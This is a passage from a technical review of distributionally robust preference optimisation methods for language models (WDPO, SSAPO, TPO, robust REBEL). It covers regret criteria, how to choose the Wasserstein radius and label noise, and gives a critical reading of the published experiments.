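This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the policy's prediction to the actual frequencies. It is convex in q, so the largest regret is always at one end of the range.

| Training | Fitted probability | Worst loss | Regret at 0.75 | Regret at 0.85 |
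|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.80 | 0.570 | 0.0074 | 0.0084 |
| Against reweighting | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0 | 0.0298 |
| Against transport | 0.70 | 0.568 | 0.0062 | 0.0611 |

The policy trained against reweighting has the lowest worst loss, as expected, but its largest regret is more than three times DPO's. Annotators are closest to an even split at a share of 0.75, so every policy has a high loss there, at least 0.562. Training on worst-case value focuses on this case and gives up accuracy at 0.85, where a better prediction would have helped more.

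The comparison somewhat disadvantages the policy trained against transport, because this range of shifts excludes the extreme pairs that policy was trained to handle. If the follower uses its budget of 0.1 on a few such pairs, DPO's regret approaches 0.028 and the transport-trained policy's approaches zero, so neither policy is better against both kinds of shift.

All these regrets are far below the theoretical bound, 2Lε. The best policy at a share of 0.85 has θ = 1.73, so L is at least 1.73 and the bound is at least 0.35, about 41 times DPO's largest regret.

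A trainer who cares about regret can minimise the largest regret directly. Over this range, the best θ makes the regrets at the two ends equal. That θ is 1.396, which gives a fitted probability of 0.802 and a largest regret of 0.0079. The resulting policy is slightly more confident than the DPO policy, whereas both kinds of training on worst-case value produce a less confident one.

### Training on worst-case regret

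*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (2025) studies this criterion for Wasserstein balls in general, as a remedy for the overly conservative decisions that optimizing worst-case value can produce. Wang, Liu and Blanchet apply it to language models in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Their policy learns from a reward model that is only a proxy for what people want. Raising the proxy reward eventually makes the responses worse, so their follower changes only the rewards, not the prompts or responses.

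The leader minimises

max over reward distributions in the ball of [best policy's expected reward − this policy's expected reward].

Expected reward is linear in the rewards, so only each response's average reward matters. With the distance that the algorithm uses, the ball's only constraint is that, for each prompt, the follower may change the average rewards of all possible responses by at most ε in total. Unlike the score on reward gaps, the result still depends on the policy after the follower has moved, because expected reward weights each response's average reward by the policy's probability of giving that response.

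Minimising worst-case regret is often computationally hard, but here the follower has a simple best response. Let r_i be the proxy reward of response i and π_i the probability the policy gives it. If the follower adds its whole budget to the reward of response k, a rival that always picks k gains ε and the policy gains only επ_k. The worst regret is therefore

ε + max over i of (r_i − επ_i) − Σ_i π_i r_i.

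The follower targets a response that has a high proxy reward but that the policy seldom gives.

Take three responses with proxy rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0, and let ε = 1. A policy that always gives the first response has a worst regret of 0.5, which occurs when the second response is actually worth 2.5. Moving probability to the second response reduces the regret in that case but lowers the expected proxy reward. The best balance makes r_i − επ_i equal for the first two responses, at probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25.

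| Criterion | Probabilities | Expected proxy reward | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 1, 0, 0 | 2.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.750 | 1.250 | 0.750 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.875 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

The middle row shows how caution about value can increase regret. That criterion penalizes the policy by ε times its largest single probability, whichever response has it, so the policy spreads its probability across responses even though the proxy prefers the first.

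Wang and colleagues call the general solution water-filling. Every response except the top one gets probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a threshold, and the top response gets the rest. The threshold falls as ε grows, so more responses get some probability. In the example, the third response gets some once ε exceeds 3.5, and at ε = 10 the probabilities are roughly 0.42, 0.37 and 0.22. As ε shrinks to zero, the policy returns to always picking the top response.

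The policy stops hedging early if the top response has too many rivals. With one response at reward 1.0 and ten at 0.8, reducing regret means giving probability to all ten at once. At ε = 1, this lowers expected reward by twice as much as it lowers regret, so the policy puts all its probability on the top response.

The water-filling solution treats each prompt separately, which assumes that the policy can choose its probabilities for one prompt without affecting any other. In a neural network the prompts share weights, so the solution gives a separate target for each prompt, and training has to compromise between these targets.

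Wang and colleagues prove that if the true rewards rank the responses in the same order as the proxy, the policy trained on regret earns at least as much true reward as the one trained on worst-case value. In the three-response example, it gives the best response probability 0.75, compared with 0.5 for the policy trained on value. But under the same assumption, always picking the response the proxy ranks highest earns even more and requires no robust training. If the second response is actually better than the first, the order of the three policies reverses, and the policy trained on value earns the most.

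They also compare regret bounds based on exposure, the largest ratio between the probability a policy gives to a response and how often such responses occur in a distribution of well-covered ones, such as the reward model's training data. Training on value gives a bound proportional to the exposure of the truly best policy. Like the bound 2L_P·ε for response pairs, it depends on the best policy and not on the robust one. Training on regret replaces exposure with differences in exposure between the best policy and its plausible rivals, so anything they share cancels. The new bound is often smaller, but a rival that concentrates on poorly covered responses can make it larger.

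### From the formula to a training algorithm

A prompt has too many possible responses to list, so Wang and colleagues turn the formula into a bonus. Raising the probability of the response that the follower would target earns that response's proxy reward and also reduces the follower's damage, which is worth an extra ε. Training can therefore proceed as usual once ε is added to that response's reward. They add the bonus to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average reward.

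The response with the largest r_i − επ_i may not be in the sample, so the algorithm uses a soft maximum, which spreads the bonus over responses in proportion to e^((r_i − επ_i)/τ). A higher temperature τ spreads it more evenly. For n possible responses, the approximation error is at most τ log n, which is a weak guarantee for text. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 300 positions, log n is about 3,450. The main experiment uses τ = 2, so the bound is about 6,900, while the rewards in that experiment rise by less than 3.

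In that experiment, a policy with half a billion parameters learned from a proxy reward model, and a larger "gold" reward model judged the results. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of comparisons. Each method's score is its highest gold reward during training, measured as a gain over the initial policy and averaged over five runs:

| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
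| Worst-case regret, soft bonus and growing radius | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO (an older method with a learned value estimate) | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Worst-case regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Training on worst-case value did worse than training without robustness, which fits the argument that worst-case training is too cautious. Averaging several reward models gave 0.94, and penalising their disagreement gave 1.00. The best method reached a higher gold reward than GRPO at a lower proxy reward, so its advantage didn't come from optimising the proxy more.

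It is less clear that the bonus caused the gain. A response's actual probability is tiny, so the algorithm divides it by the total for the sampled group. For a group of G responses, call the result p_k, write ε̃ for the rescaled radius, and let e_k = e^((r_k − ε̃p_k)/τ). The printed bonus is

ε̃ · G · e_k / Σ_j (e_j/p_j).

If all the sampled responses are equally likely, this matches the theory. But long responses can differ enormously in probability. A difference of 0.14 per token in average log-probability makes one 100-token response a million times less likely than another.

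The radius in the best method, ε̃, also grows during training, by ten times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the initial policy. That divergence peaked at 32.5, so ε̃ reached at least 325. At ε̃ = 325, if two responses have equal proxy rewards and their shares of the group's probability are 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely one gets a bonus of 260, which is far larger than any difference in proxy reward. If it is instead a million times less likely than the other, neither bonus exceeds 0.0007. Logging the bonuses would show which case dominated. The simpler variant gives its bonus to one sampled response, so the bonus can't vanish this way, and that variant finished below GRPO.

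The gold reward is not human judgment, and it wasn't entirely separate from training. Wang and colleagues never used the gold model to update the policy, but their procedure uses a stronger reward model to estimate the starting radius and to tune the temperature and the growth of the radius. A team with only the proxy would have to choose those settings, and decide when to stop training, without that help.

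## Setting the radius

The radius ε has to cover several differences between the training pairs and the data the policy will be used on later. The pairs are a finite sample, some of their labels are wrong, and future users may have different tastes from the annotators. If each difference is measured as a Wasserstein distance, the triangle inequality guarantees that a radius equal to the sum of the distances is always large enough, but it is often larger than necessary because the differences can overlap or partly cancel.

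### Sampling error

In one dimension, W1 is the area between two cumulative curves, which give the share of mass at or below each point. If the true share at some point is F, the share in a sample of N pairs typically differs from it by about √(F(1 − F)/N), so the area shrinks like 1/√N. For normally distributed gaps with a standard deviation of 1, the average W1 distance between the sample and the true distribution is about 1.3/√N. That is 0.029 for SSAPO's 2,000 seed pairs and 0.007 for the 30,000 pairs in its largest round.

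Text embeddings have many dimensions, which makes the sampling error much larger. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, prove that the average W1 error is at most of order N^(−1/2) in one dimension, N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) in two and N^(−1/d) in three or more, provided the tails are not too heavy. Leaving out the constants, the rates give:

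| Dimension | 2,000 pairs | 30,000 pairs | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.022 | 0.006 | 4 times |
| 3 | 0.079 | 0.032 | 8 times |
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 1,024 times |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.90 | about 10³⁰ times |

If N points are scattered uniformly at random over a cube cut into N equal cells, about 37% of the cells stay empty on average, and the mass that belongs in them has to come from roughly a cell's width away. In d dimensions, a cell's width is N^(−1/d) of the cube's side. With 30,000 cells in 100 dimensions, that is still 90% of the side. Embeddings may do better than their nominal dimension suggests. According to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017), the convergence rate depends on the data's intrinsic dimension, which can be far lower.

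A robust loss can still be an upper bound on the true average loss when the true distribution lies outside the ball. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) contrasts the Wasserstein rates with the law of large numbers, under which the error of an average shrinks like 1/√N in any dimension. Training only requires the average loss to be accurate, so a radius of order 1/√N can be enough to cover sampling error, even on embeddings.

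The one-dimensional figures assume that the policy was chosen before the sample was drawn, but a trained policy usually has larger gaps on its training pairs than on new ones. Measuring the difference between training and held-out gaps is safer. With equal numbers of training and held-out pairs, W1 is the average absolute difference between matching positions in the two sorted lists of gaps. Fournier and Guillin also bound the chance of an unusually large error, which in principle gives a radius for any confidence level, but their theorem doesn't specify the constants.

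### What the estimation rates cover

Xu and colleagues proved that the parameters WDPO and KLDPO fit to n pairs converge, at a rate of n^(−1/4), to those the same method would fit to unlimited data at the same radius. This result does not show whether the radius suits the shift.

Their constants are also large. With β = 0.1, parameter and response-feature vectors of length at most 1, and 95% confidence, the WDPO bound on the squared error is at least 516d/√n for d features and n pairs. The squared error can't exceed 4 when the parameter vectors have length at most 1, so with 40 features the bound is informative only beyond about 27 million pairs.

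The factor d enters Xu and colleagues' bound implicitly, through their coverage constant. This constant is the least amount by which the features vary in any direction, and it can't exceed 4/d here. Sahu and Wells point out this hidden dependence. They also identify a gap in the proof, which shows that the sample loss is accurate for a fixed policy but then applies the result to a policy chosen using the same sample.

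Sahu and Wells fill the gap for a robust form of REBEL, a method that fits changes in the policy's log-probabilities to differences in numerical reward. They first bound the squared error by a multiple of √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and then improve this to d/n for Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler balls. Here d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs in one round, because REBEL samples new responses every round. With 100 features and 10,000 pairs, √(d/n) is 0.1 and d/n is 0.01. In their introduction, Sahu and Wells extend the faster rate to WDPO and KLDPO, but when they discuss the theorems they say only that the argument should carry over if the DPO loss meets certain conditions.

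Both papers assume log-linear policies and coverage under every distribution in the ball, and Sahu and Wells also assume linear rewards. The coverage assumption limits the radius. In the example with cited sources, a follower that can move ψ can shrink every difference from 1 to 1 − ε, which lowers the mean of ψ² from 1 to (1 − ε)². At ε = 1 every difference is zero, so coverage fails and the theorems no longer apply. For Kullback–Leibler balls, larger radii need lower reweighting temperatures, and the constants grow exponentially as the temperature falls.

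The theorems keep the radius fixed as the number of pairs, n, grows, but the approximation behind WDPO, which Sahu and Wells also use, requires a radius of order 1/√n. Such a radius would shrink almost fourfold between 2,000 and 30,000 pairs, even if the share of wrong labels stayed the same.

### From label noise to a distance

Flipping a pair's label moves its gap ξ by 2|ξ|, so correcting a share η of wrong labels moves the distribution by at most 2η times the average |ξ| of the affected pairs. For η = 25%, this bound is 0.5 when the average is 1 and 0.05 when it is 0.1.

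The actual distance can be smaller than the upper limit because W1 does not depend on which pair has which gap. Suppose random errors flip a quarter of the labels at each of four equally common gaps, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The flips at −1 and 1 cancel out, leaving a net move of 1/16 of the mass from 2 to −2. The distance is 0.25, half the upper limit, so the radius is smaller even though a quarter of the labels are still wrong.

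To estimate η, two annotators can independently relabel a sample. If each makes random errors at rate η, they disagree on a share 2η(1 − η) of the pairs, so 18% disagreement implies an error rate of 10%. But this counts differences in taste as errors. If 80% of people prefer one response, two careful annotators disagree 32% of the time, and a policy that predicts 0.80 is already right. Someone has to read a sample of the disputed pairs to distinguish errors from differences in taste. The estimate also misses errors that both annotators make. Dong warns that labels can be systematically wrong, and annotators following the same bad guideline will agree on the same error.

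If the errors are random and η is known and below one half, a trainer can correct for them without widening the ball. The loss

[(1 − η)ℓ(ξ) − ηℓ(−ξ)]/(1 − 2η)

has the same average under noisy labels as the ordinary loss has under clean ones. This is the idea behind rDPO, one of the methods that *TPO* uses for comparison. A radius is more useful for errors whose pattern nobody knows.

TPO's label radius is a share of flipped labels, so it needs no conversion as the gaps grow. Its leaderboard experiments use nonzero radii of 0.01 and 0.05 for models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, and 0.005 and 0.01 for models with 8 billion. On a single pair, the best gap is 5.29 at a radius of 0.005, 4.60 at 0.01 and 2.94 at 0.05.

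A ball on response pairs measures the same error in yet another way. Swapping two responses moves each into the other's place, so the transport cost is twice the distance between the texts if the distances add. That cost is small when the responses are near-paraphrases, however confident the policy is. Zhu and colleagues list a badly specified transport cost among the choices that can make an optimal-transport method fail. No choice of ε can correct the relative costs of different errors.

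### What a radius of 0.01 allows

Chu and colleagues recommend ε = 0.01 by default, with 0.005–0.02 for capable models and 0.01–0.05 for smaller ones. How much label noise this covers depends on the policy's gaps and on whether the solver receives gaps or probabilities, which the printed algorithm leaves unclear. At ε = 0.01, if all gaps have the same size:

| Size of gap | Cost of a flip, gaps | Share covered | Cost of a flip, probabilities | Share covered |
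|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 5% | 0.050 | 20% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5% | 0.462 | 2.2% |
| 4 | 8 | 0.125% | 0.964 | 1.0% |

At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, every gap is zero, so flipping labels adds no Wasserstein distance. Chu and colleagues test robustness with 25% of labels flipped. With gaps of 1, covering that much noise takes a radius of 0.5, fifty times their default.

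DPO's β changes the units too. The gap is β times a difference in log-probability ratios, so for a given policy, halving β halves every gap and every distance. Chu and colleagues use a β of 0.1 for their Mistral model and 0.05 for their Llama model, so a radius of 0.01 is equivalent to an average change in the log-ratio difference of 0.1 for Mistral and 0.2 for Llama. With enough training, the gaps may end up similar despite the different β. If annotators split 80/20, a fully fitted DPO policy has a gap of 1.39 at either β, but the log-ratio difference is 13.9 when β is 0.1 and 27.7 when β is 0.05.

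Smaller radii for stronger models make sense if those models label their own responses more accurately. But stronger models may also have larger gaps, which require larger radii. For example, a weak model with 20% wrong labels and a typical gap of 0.1 needs a radius of 0.04, while a strong one with 5% wrong labels and a typical gap of 1 needs 0.1.

The recommended radii are also too small to change training much if the ball is defined over gaps. In the four-point example with a clip limit of −3, ε = 0.01 lets the follower move 2% of the probability mass of the pair at −1. The corrected leader update weights that pair 0.4% more than DPO does and doesn't change the weights of the other three. At ε = 0.05, the extra weight is 1.9%. SSAPO's update as printed doesn't use the radius, so unless the code differs, the experiments can't show that 0.01 is a good choice.

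Xu and colleagues report WDPO results for radii of 0.005 and 0.01, but these values scale WDPO's gradient penalty and don't help in choosing a W1 radius on gaps.

### A tuning procedure

The training pairs alone can't show how a future population will differ. The best available substitute for future data is a set of pairs from a later month, another region or a group that the training data under-represent. Suppose held-out pairs from the original population have gaps of −1, 0, 1 and 2, and pairs from a new group have −2, −1, 1 and 2. Matched in sorted order, the gaps differ by 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the distance is their average, 0.5. Real samples should be much larger, and the distance between two random samples from the original population shows how much of the measured distance is due to chance.

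For a ball on gaps, a workable procedure is:

1. Fix β, the clip limit and the scale (gaps or probabilities), and confirm in the code which scale the solver uses.
2. Estimate the rate of wrong labels by relabelling a sample, separately for human labels and self-annotated ones.
3. Compute the current policy's gaps on held-out pairs. Multiply the error rate by twice the average absolute gap, then add the sampling error and the measured distance to the new group.
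4. Train with ε = 0 and with several radii up to this total, each about three times the last. Compare the policies on shifted pairs that played no part in step 3, and keep another shifted set for the final test.
5. Recompute the gaps and the error rate after each round of training or self-annotation, and convert again.

With 30,000 pairs, a typical gap of 1, 5% wrong labels and a distance of 0.15 to the new group, sampling error contributes 0.007, wrong labels 0.1 and the shift to the new group 0.15, for a total of about 0.26. If careful annotators labelled the new group's pairs, the distance from the training gaps to the new group's gaps already includes sampling error and wrong labels, so adding those terms would count them twice.

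Step 5 matters because the radius needed for label noise grows with the gaps. Computing the distances separately by topic also helps. Gaps might fall on medical questions and rise on cooking questions while the overall distribution stays the same, and a single distance would not show either change.

The choice in step 4 depends on the aim. For worst-case value, the best radius is the one with the lowest loss on its worst shifted set. For regret, the same rule applies after subtracting from each loss the lowest loss that any candidate policy achieves on that set. Either way, the result fits the shifts that someone thought to collect, and Dong cautions that robustness to those shifts is not universal alignment.

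### Signs of a poor radius

A radius is too small if the loss on shifted pairs exceeds the worst mean loss computed for the ball by more than sampling error can explain. No distribution inside the ball can produce so high a loss, so the shifted data must lie outside it, either because they are too far away or because some gaps are below the clip limit. Corrected weights that all stay within about 1% of 1 are a weaker sign. The policy is then nearly the same as one trained with DPO, which is fine if DPO already does well on the shifted pairs.

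When the radius is too large, the policy stops using useful information. In the example with cited sources, a follower that can move ψ lowers the fitted probability to 0.80 − ε. At ε = 0.3 the probability is 0.50, and the policy ignores sources. On real data, the signs are predictions that drift towards 0.50 and a loss that rises on unshifted pairs with no improvement on shifted ones. If the gaps have a clip limit, another sign is that the follower moves a large share of the mass to that limit. The leader's gradient is zero once that share reaches 100%.

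If the policy is the same at radii of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the radius is probably not the problem. Either the ball is defined over gaps with no clip limit, in which case every radius gives the DPO policy, or the policy update doesn't use the follower's answer.

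## Testing whether the policy became more robust

A robust policy should do better than a DPO policy on shifted data, ideally without doing much worse on unshifted data. SSAPO's published experiments measure neither directly. Chu and colleagues mostly compare the quality of the policies' answers on one fixed set of instructions. This comparison can show that the whole training procedure works, but further controls are needed to show what the follower contributed.

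### SSAPO's main results

The training data come from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 prompts with rated responses. Chu and colleagues keep the labels of 2,000 pairs as a seed set. They use only the prompts from the other 58,000, split into rounds of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000. They describe the seed labels as human, although UltraFeedback's ratings come from GPT-4. In each round, the policy labels two of its own responses to every prompt. They train two policies this way, one starting from a Mistral-7B model fine-tuned on example conversations and the other from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The main text describes three rounds, but the appendix lists only two for Llama.

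On AlpacaEval 2.0, each policy answers 805 instructions, and a language model judges the answers against GPT-4's. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which removes the effect of length by regression. MT-Bench covers mathematics, coding, role-play and writing over several turns, and GPT-4 scores the answers out of 10. The closest baseline is SPA (Spread Preference Annotation), a method by Kim and colleagues that also starts from 2,000 labelled pairs and uses the policy to label the rest.

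| Policy | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, DPO on the seed pairs | 9.03 | 7.68 | 6.81 |
| Mistral, repeated DPO, language model as judge | 9.28 | 9.18 | 6.67 |
| Mistral, repeated DPO, separate reward model | 11.87 | 9.46 | 6.98 |
| Mistral, SPA | 15.39 | 21.13 | 6.94 |
| Mistral, SSAPO | 24.44 | 35.82 | 6.68 |
| Llama, DPO on the seed pairs | 20.61 | 18.04 | – |
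| Llama, SPA | 21.85 | 24.95 | 7.86 |
| Llama, SSAPO | 33.33 | 40.12 | 8.03 |

SSAPO makes large gains on AlpacaEval, beating SPA by 9 points on Mistral and 11 on Llama with length controlled. The MT-Bench scores support this improvement only for Llama, although Chu and colleagues say they corroborate it. On Mistral, SSAPO's policy scores below SPA's and slightly below the policy trained only on the seed pairs.

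Most of the baseline figures come from the SPA paper, so the comparison includes any difference between the two teams' training set-ups. That difference may be substantial. With a radius of zero, SSAPO is self-annotated DPO with no follower, and it still reaches 19.76% on Mistral, which is 4.4 points above SPA and about half of SSAPO's lead.

Chu and colleagues also compare their Mistral policy with Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. Their table lists a length-controlled win rate of 21.4% and a raw rate of 32.7% for Mistral Large, so the smaller policy scores higher on both. The introduction of the paper's first version gives these numbers the other way round, citing the AlpacaEval leaderboard. If that order is right, Mistral Large's length-controlled win rate is 8 points higher than the policy's.

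### Does the radius matter?

The test closest to the theory varies ε and keeps the rest of the procedure. On Mistral, Chu and colleagues report:

| ε | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (%) | 19.76 | 24.44 | 22.42 | 23.20 | 19.78 |
| Raw win rate (%) | 26.58 | 35.82 | 32.30 | 32.92 | 25.84 |

They conclude that a moderate radius helps and that 0.1 is too pessimistic. The results fit this conclusion, but each column appears to come from a single training run, so the effect has to be compared with how much results vary for other reasons.

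The first version has a small test of this, which the NeurIPS version leaves out. Chu and colleagues trained Mistral from three different seed sets:

| Seed set | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.43 | 29.10 | 2,648 |
| 2 | 23.20 | 32.92 | 3,416 |
| 3 | 23.75 | 24.47 | 2,121 |

Only the raw win rate rises with length, not the length-controlled rate. Self-generated training responses are at most 300 tokens long, or about 900 characters by the paper's estimate. On AlpacaEval, which measures length in characters, these policies' answers are on average more than twice as long as any response they trained on during self-annotation.

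The variation between seed sets is enough to explain all the differences in raw win rate in the radius test. Win rates across the three seed sets have a standard deviation of 4.2 points. If the radius had no effect and five runs varied by that much, the best and worst would differ by about 9.8 points on average. In the radius test, they differed by 10.0 points.

The length-controlled rates look better for SSAPO. Their standard deviation across seed sets is 0.66 points, which predicts a range of about 1.5 points over five runs, while the range in the radius test is 4.7. But three runs give a very imprecise estimate of a standard deviation. If the variation is normal, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation is about 0.3 to 4.2 points, and at the upper end seed variation alone could easily produce the range in the radius test.

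Other results give some idea of where in that interval the truth lies:

| What changed (Mistral) | Results | Range, length-controlled | Range, raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, 0 to 0.1 | 5 | 4.68 | 9.98 |
| Number of tangents, 5 to 7 | 3 | 4.15 | 7.08 |
| Seed set | 3 | 1.32 | 8.45 |
| Nothing stated (two tables) | 2 | 2.46 | 3.89 |

The last row compares Mistral's main result with the clean-label figure in the label-noise test, 26.90% length-controlled and 31.93% raw. Chu and colleagues don't explain why the two differ.

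The tangent test is informative because the number of tangents should, in theory, hardly affect the win rate. The win rate was 22.89% with five tangents, 23.20% with six and 19.05% with seven. Chu and colleagues attribute the drop at seven to an unstable solver. That is possible, but the win rate still varied almost as much as it did when the radius changed. If the code follows the printed update, in which every pair has weight 1, neither the radius nor the number of tangents affects training, and both tests measure noise.

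The smallest and largest radii performed worst, which is weak evidence that the radius has an effect. If it had none, those two would still be the worst performers one time in ten. I think this is enough reason to repeat the experiment, but hardly enough to prefer a radius of 0.01.

The figures 23.20 and 32.92 appear in all three tests: the radius test at 0.05, the tangent test at six tangents, and the seed-set test for the second set. They probably come from a single run, in which case the tangent and seed-set tests used a radius of 0.05, five times the recommended default.

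The group-size results are harder to reconcile with the main result. Mistral's length-controlled win rate was 13.70% with groups of 100 pairs, 14.81% with 200 and 16.95% with 300, and Chu and colleagues conclude that larger groups allow finer reweighting. But the main result, which uses their default group size of 100, is 24.44%. All three figures are also below the 19.76% that the policy reached with no follower. They may come from an earlier round or a smaller run, and they can't support a choice of group size until that is clear.

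### Training on flipped labels

In the NeurIPS version, Chu and colleagues swap the preferred and rejected responses in 25% of the seed pairs and run SSAPO again from the start:

| Policy | Clean seed labels, length-controlled / raw (%) | 25% flipped, length-controlled / raw (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 26.90 / 31.93 | 19.70 / 18.51 |
| Llama | 33.33 / 40.12 | 43.74 / 46.70 |

They describe Mistral's loss as a degradation of about 7–13%, but these figures are percentage points. Relative to its starting values, Mistral lost 27% of its length-controlled win rate and 42% of its raw win rate. They interpret the loss as bounded, in line with the regret theorem. For Llama, they suggest that the noise acts as a regulariser, because the follower explores more of the ball and keeps the policy from overfitting a small seed set.

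The regret theorem doesn't predict either result, because it bounds the loss on preference pairs and nothing connects that loss to a win rate against GPT-4. Also, when the gaps are of ordinary size, a radius of 0.01 only covers shifts that flip far fewer than 25% of the labels.

Label noise can regularise a policy even without a follower. Suppose the clean labels favour one kind of response 90% of the time. Randomly flipping a quarter of them lowers this to 70%, and the gap that DPO fits falls from 2.20 to 0.85, so the policy moves less from its starting point. This could help Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on preferences, and hurt the Mistral model, which had been trained only on example conversations and had more to learn from the seed pairs.

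Response length may also explain the result. With clean labels, the raw win rate is higher than the length-controlled win rate by 5.0 points for Mistral and 6.8 for Llama. After the label flips, the differences are −1.2 and 3.0 points. Both drops would be expected if noisy seed labels weakened a bias toward long answers that self-annotation would otherwise have amplified. The average response lengths would show whether that happened.

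The Llama result may instead be a lucky run. The 10-point gain from corrupting the labels is more than twice the gain credited to the follower in the radius test, so if chance produced the larger gain, it can easily produce the smaller one too. If the gain is real, plain DPO needs to be tested to see whether it gains as much.

The test lacks a control with the same corruption at ε = 0. Without it, the test shows how SSAPO as a whole responds to bad labels, but not whether the follower is responsible. *TPO* includes such a comparison for its own method, training Llama-3.2-1B on partly flipped labels and testing on clean ones. When the flips are random, rDPO does best, as expected, because it explicitly corrects for random flips. TPO generally beats DPO and is close to Dr. DPO. In a harsher version, the attacker flips the clearest pairs, those with the largest difference in reward. Dr. DPO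 then does well at low rates of corruption, and TPO beats all the baselines at high rates. The ranking of the methods therefore depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many.

### Experiments that shift the test data

AlpacaEval's instructions differ from UltraFeedback's, so SSAPO's policies face some shift. But nobody measured the shift, and it is the same in every comparison. Three groups of researchers have instead built test sets that differ from the training data in a known way.

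Xu and colleagues designed two such tests for WDPO and KLDPO, and Sahu and Wells repeat both designs with their robust versions of REBEL alongside. One uses short texts labelled with emotions. A reward model scores each response for anger and for fear, between 0 and 1, and a weight α mixes the scores:

reward = α · anger + (1 − α) · fear.

The policies are all based on GPT-2, a small model, and are trained on preferences generated with α = 0.1. The test then varies α from 0 to 1 and records the average mixed reward over 64 held-out prompts.

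Sahu and Wells find that DPO and ordinary REBEL score well near α = 0.1, but their scores fall linearly as α moves away from that value. WDPO and KLDPO are modestly more robust than DPO, and the Wasserstein and Kullback–Leibler versions of REBEL are more robust than both. Training with a χ² ball, which limits the average squared change in the weights of the training pairs, produces the most stable policy.

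The linear decline, which they take as a sign of over-optimisation, follows from the definition of the test. For a fixed policy, the average mixed reward is α times its average anger score plus (1 − α) times its average fear score. This is a straight line whatever the training method, and it shows only those two averages. Suppose one policy averages 0.9 for fear and 0.2 for anger, and another averages 0.7 and 0.6. The first earns 0.83 at α = 0.1 and 0.20 at α = 1, while the second earns 0.69 and 0.60. The second policy has a flatter line because it produces both emotions, but it scores 0.14 lower on unshifted data (α = 0.1). Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how likely a large α is.

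Under a second mixing rule, anger^α · fear^(1 − α), a policy's average score is a convex function of α rather than a straight line, so its score in the middle of the range can't be above the line joining its scores at the two ends.

We can calculate an upper limit on the size of this shift. If the scores enter the Bradley–Terry formula unscaled, the reward difference in any pair is between −1 and 1, so the probability of either label is between 0.27 and 0.73. Going from α = 0.1 to α = 1 then changes that probability by at most 0.42. If the pairs stay the same and flipping one label counts as a distance of 1, even the most extreme test is within 0.42 of the training labels.

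The other design from Xu and colleagues uses ArmoRM, a reward model that rates responses on 19 objectives such as honesty and verbosity. Sahu and Wells train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on mixtures of two objectives and use 128 prompts to score it on five. Three of the five (honesty, coherence and an overall score) are not used in training. Scores on these unseen objectives drop with DPO and REBEL. WDPO and KLDPO recover some of the loss, and the robust versions of REBEL recover more. This test is closer to real use than the emotion test, but ArmoRM supplies both the training preferences and the test scores, so a policy that exploits its quirks could look robust.

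Sahu and Wells's third test avoids this problem. They train Llama models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, sampling ten responses per prompt and keeping the ones ArmoRM rates best and worst. They then test on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons not used to train any of the policies. A policy wins on a pair if its reward gap is positive. They report that robust REBEL outperforms the earlier robust and non-robust methods here too.

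REBEL and DPO train on different data with different losses, so comparing robust REBEL with WDPO doesn't isolate the effect of robustness. The relevant comparisons are between robust REBEL and ordinary REBEL, and between WDPO and DPO.

### What robustness costs on unshifted data

*TPO* has the most complete figures for WDPO. Its benchmark again uses the emotion texts, clustered into six groups. One test changes the groups' shares, another replaces words in the prompts with synonyms, a third changes the mix of two reward functions used to produce the labels, and a fourth does all three at once. *TPO* reports preference accuracy, the percentage of pairs that a policy ranks correctly, on average and in the worst group.

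| Model and training | Unshifted, average | Unshifted, worst group | All three shifts, average | All three shifts, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, DPO | 86.87 | 77.78 | 82.60 | 76.40 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, WDPO | 84.87 | 84.13 | 84.21 | 78.76 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TPO | 86.95 | 85.12 | 85.25 | 79.94 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, DPO | 88.75 | 86.19 | 87.44 | 82.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WDPO | 87.53 | 84.17 | 86.71 | 81.16 |
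| Llama-3.2-1B, TPO (groups only) | 89.03 | 87.02 | 87.54 | 82.90 |

On Qwen, WDPO behaves as a robust method should, with average accuracy 2.0 points below DPO's on unshifted data but 1.6 points above it under the combined shift. On Llama, it loses 1.2 points on unshifted data and gains nothing under the combined shift. WDPO trails DPO on nine of the ten Llama figures, which cover two measures on the unshifted data and on each of the four shifts. The exception is the worst group under synonym replacement, where WDPO leads by 0.4 points.

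A likely reason is that there was little to recover on Llama, where DPO loses only 1.3 points under the combined shift, compared with 4.3 on Qwen. A robust method gives something up for protection in both cases, but the protection helps more when the ordinary policy is fragile.

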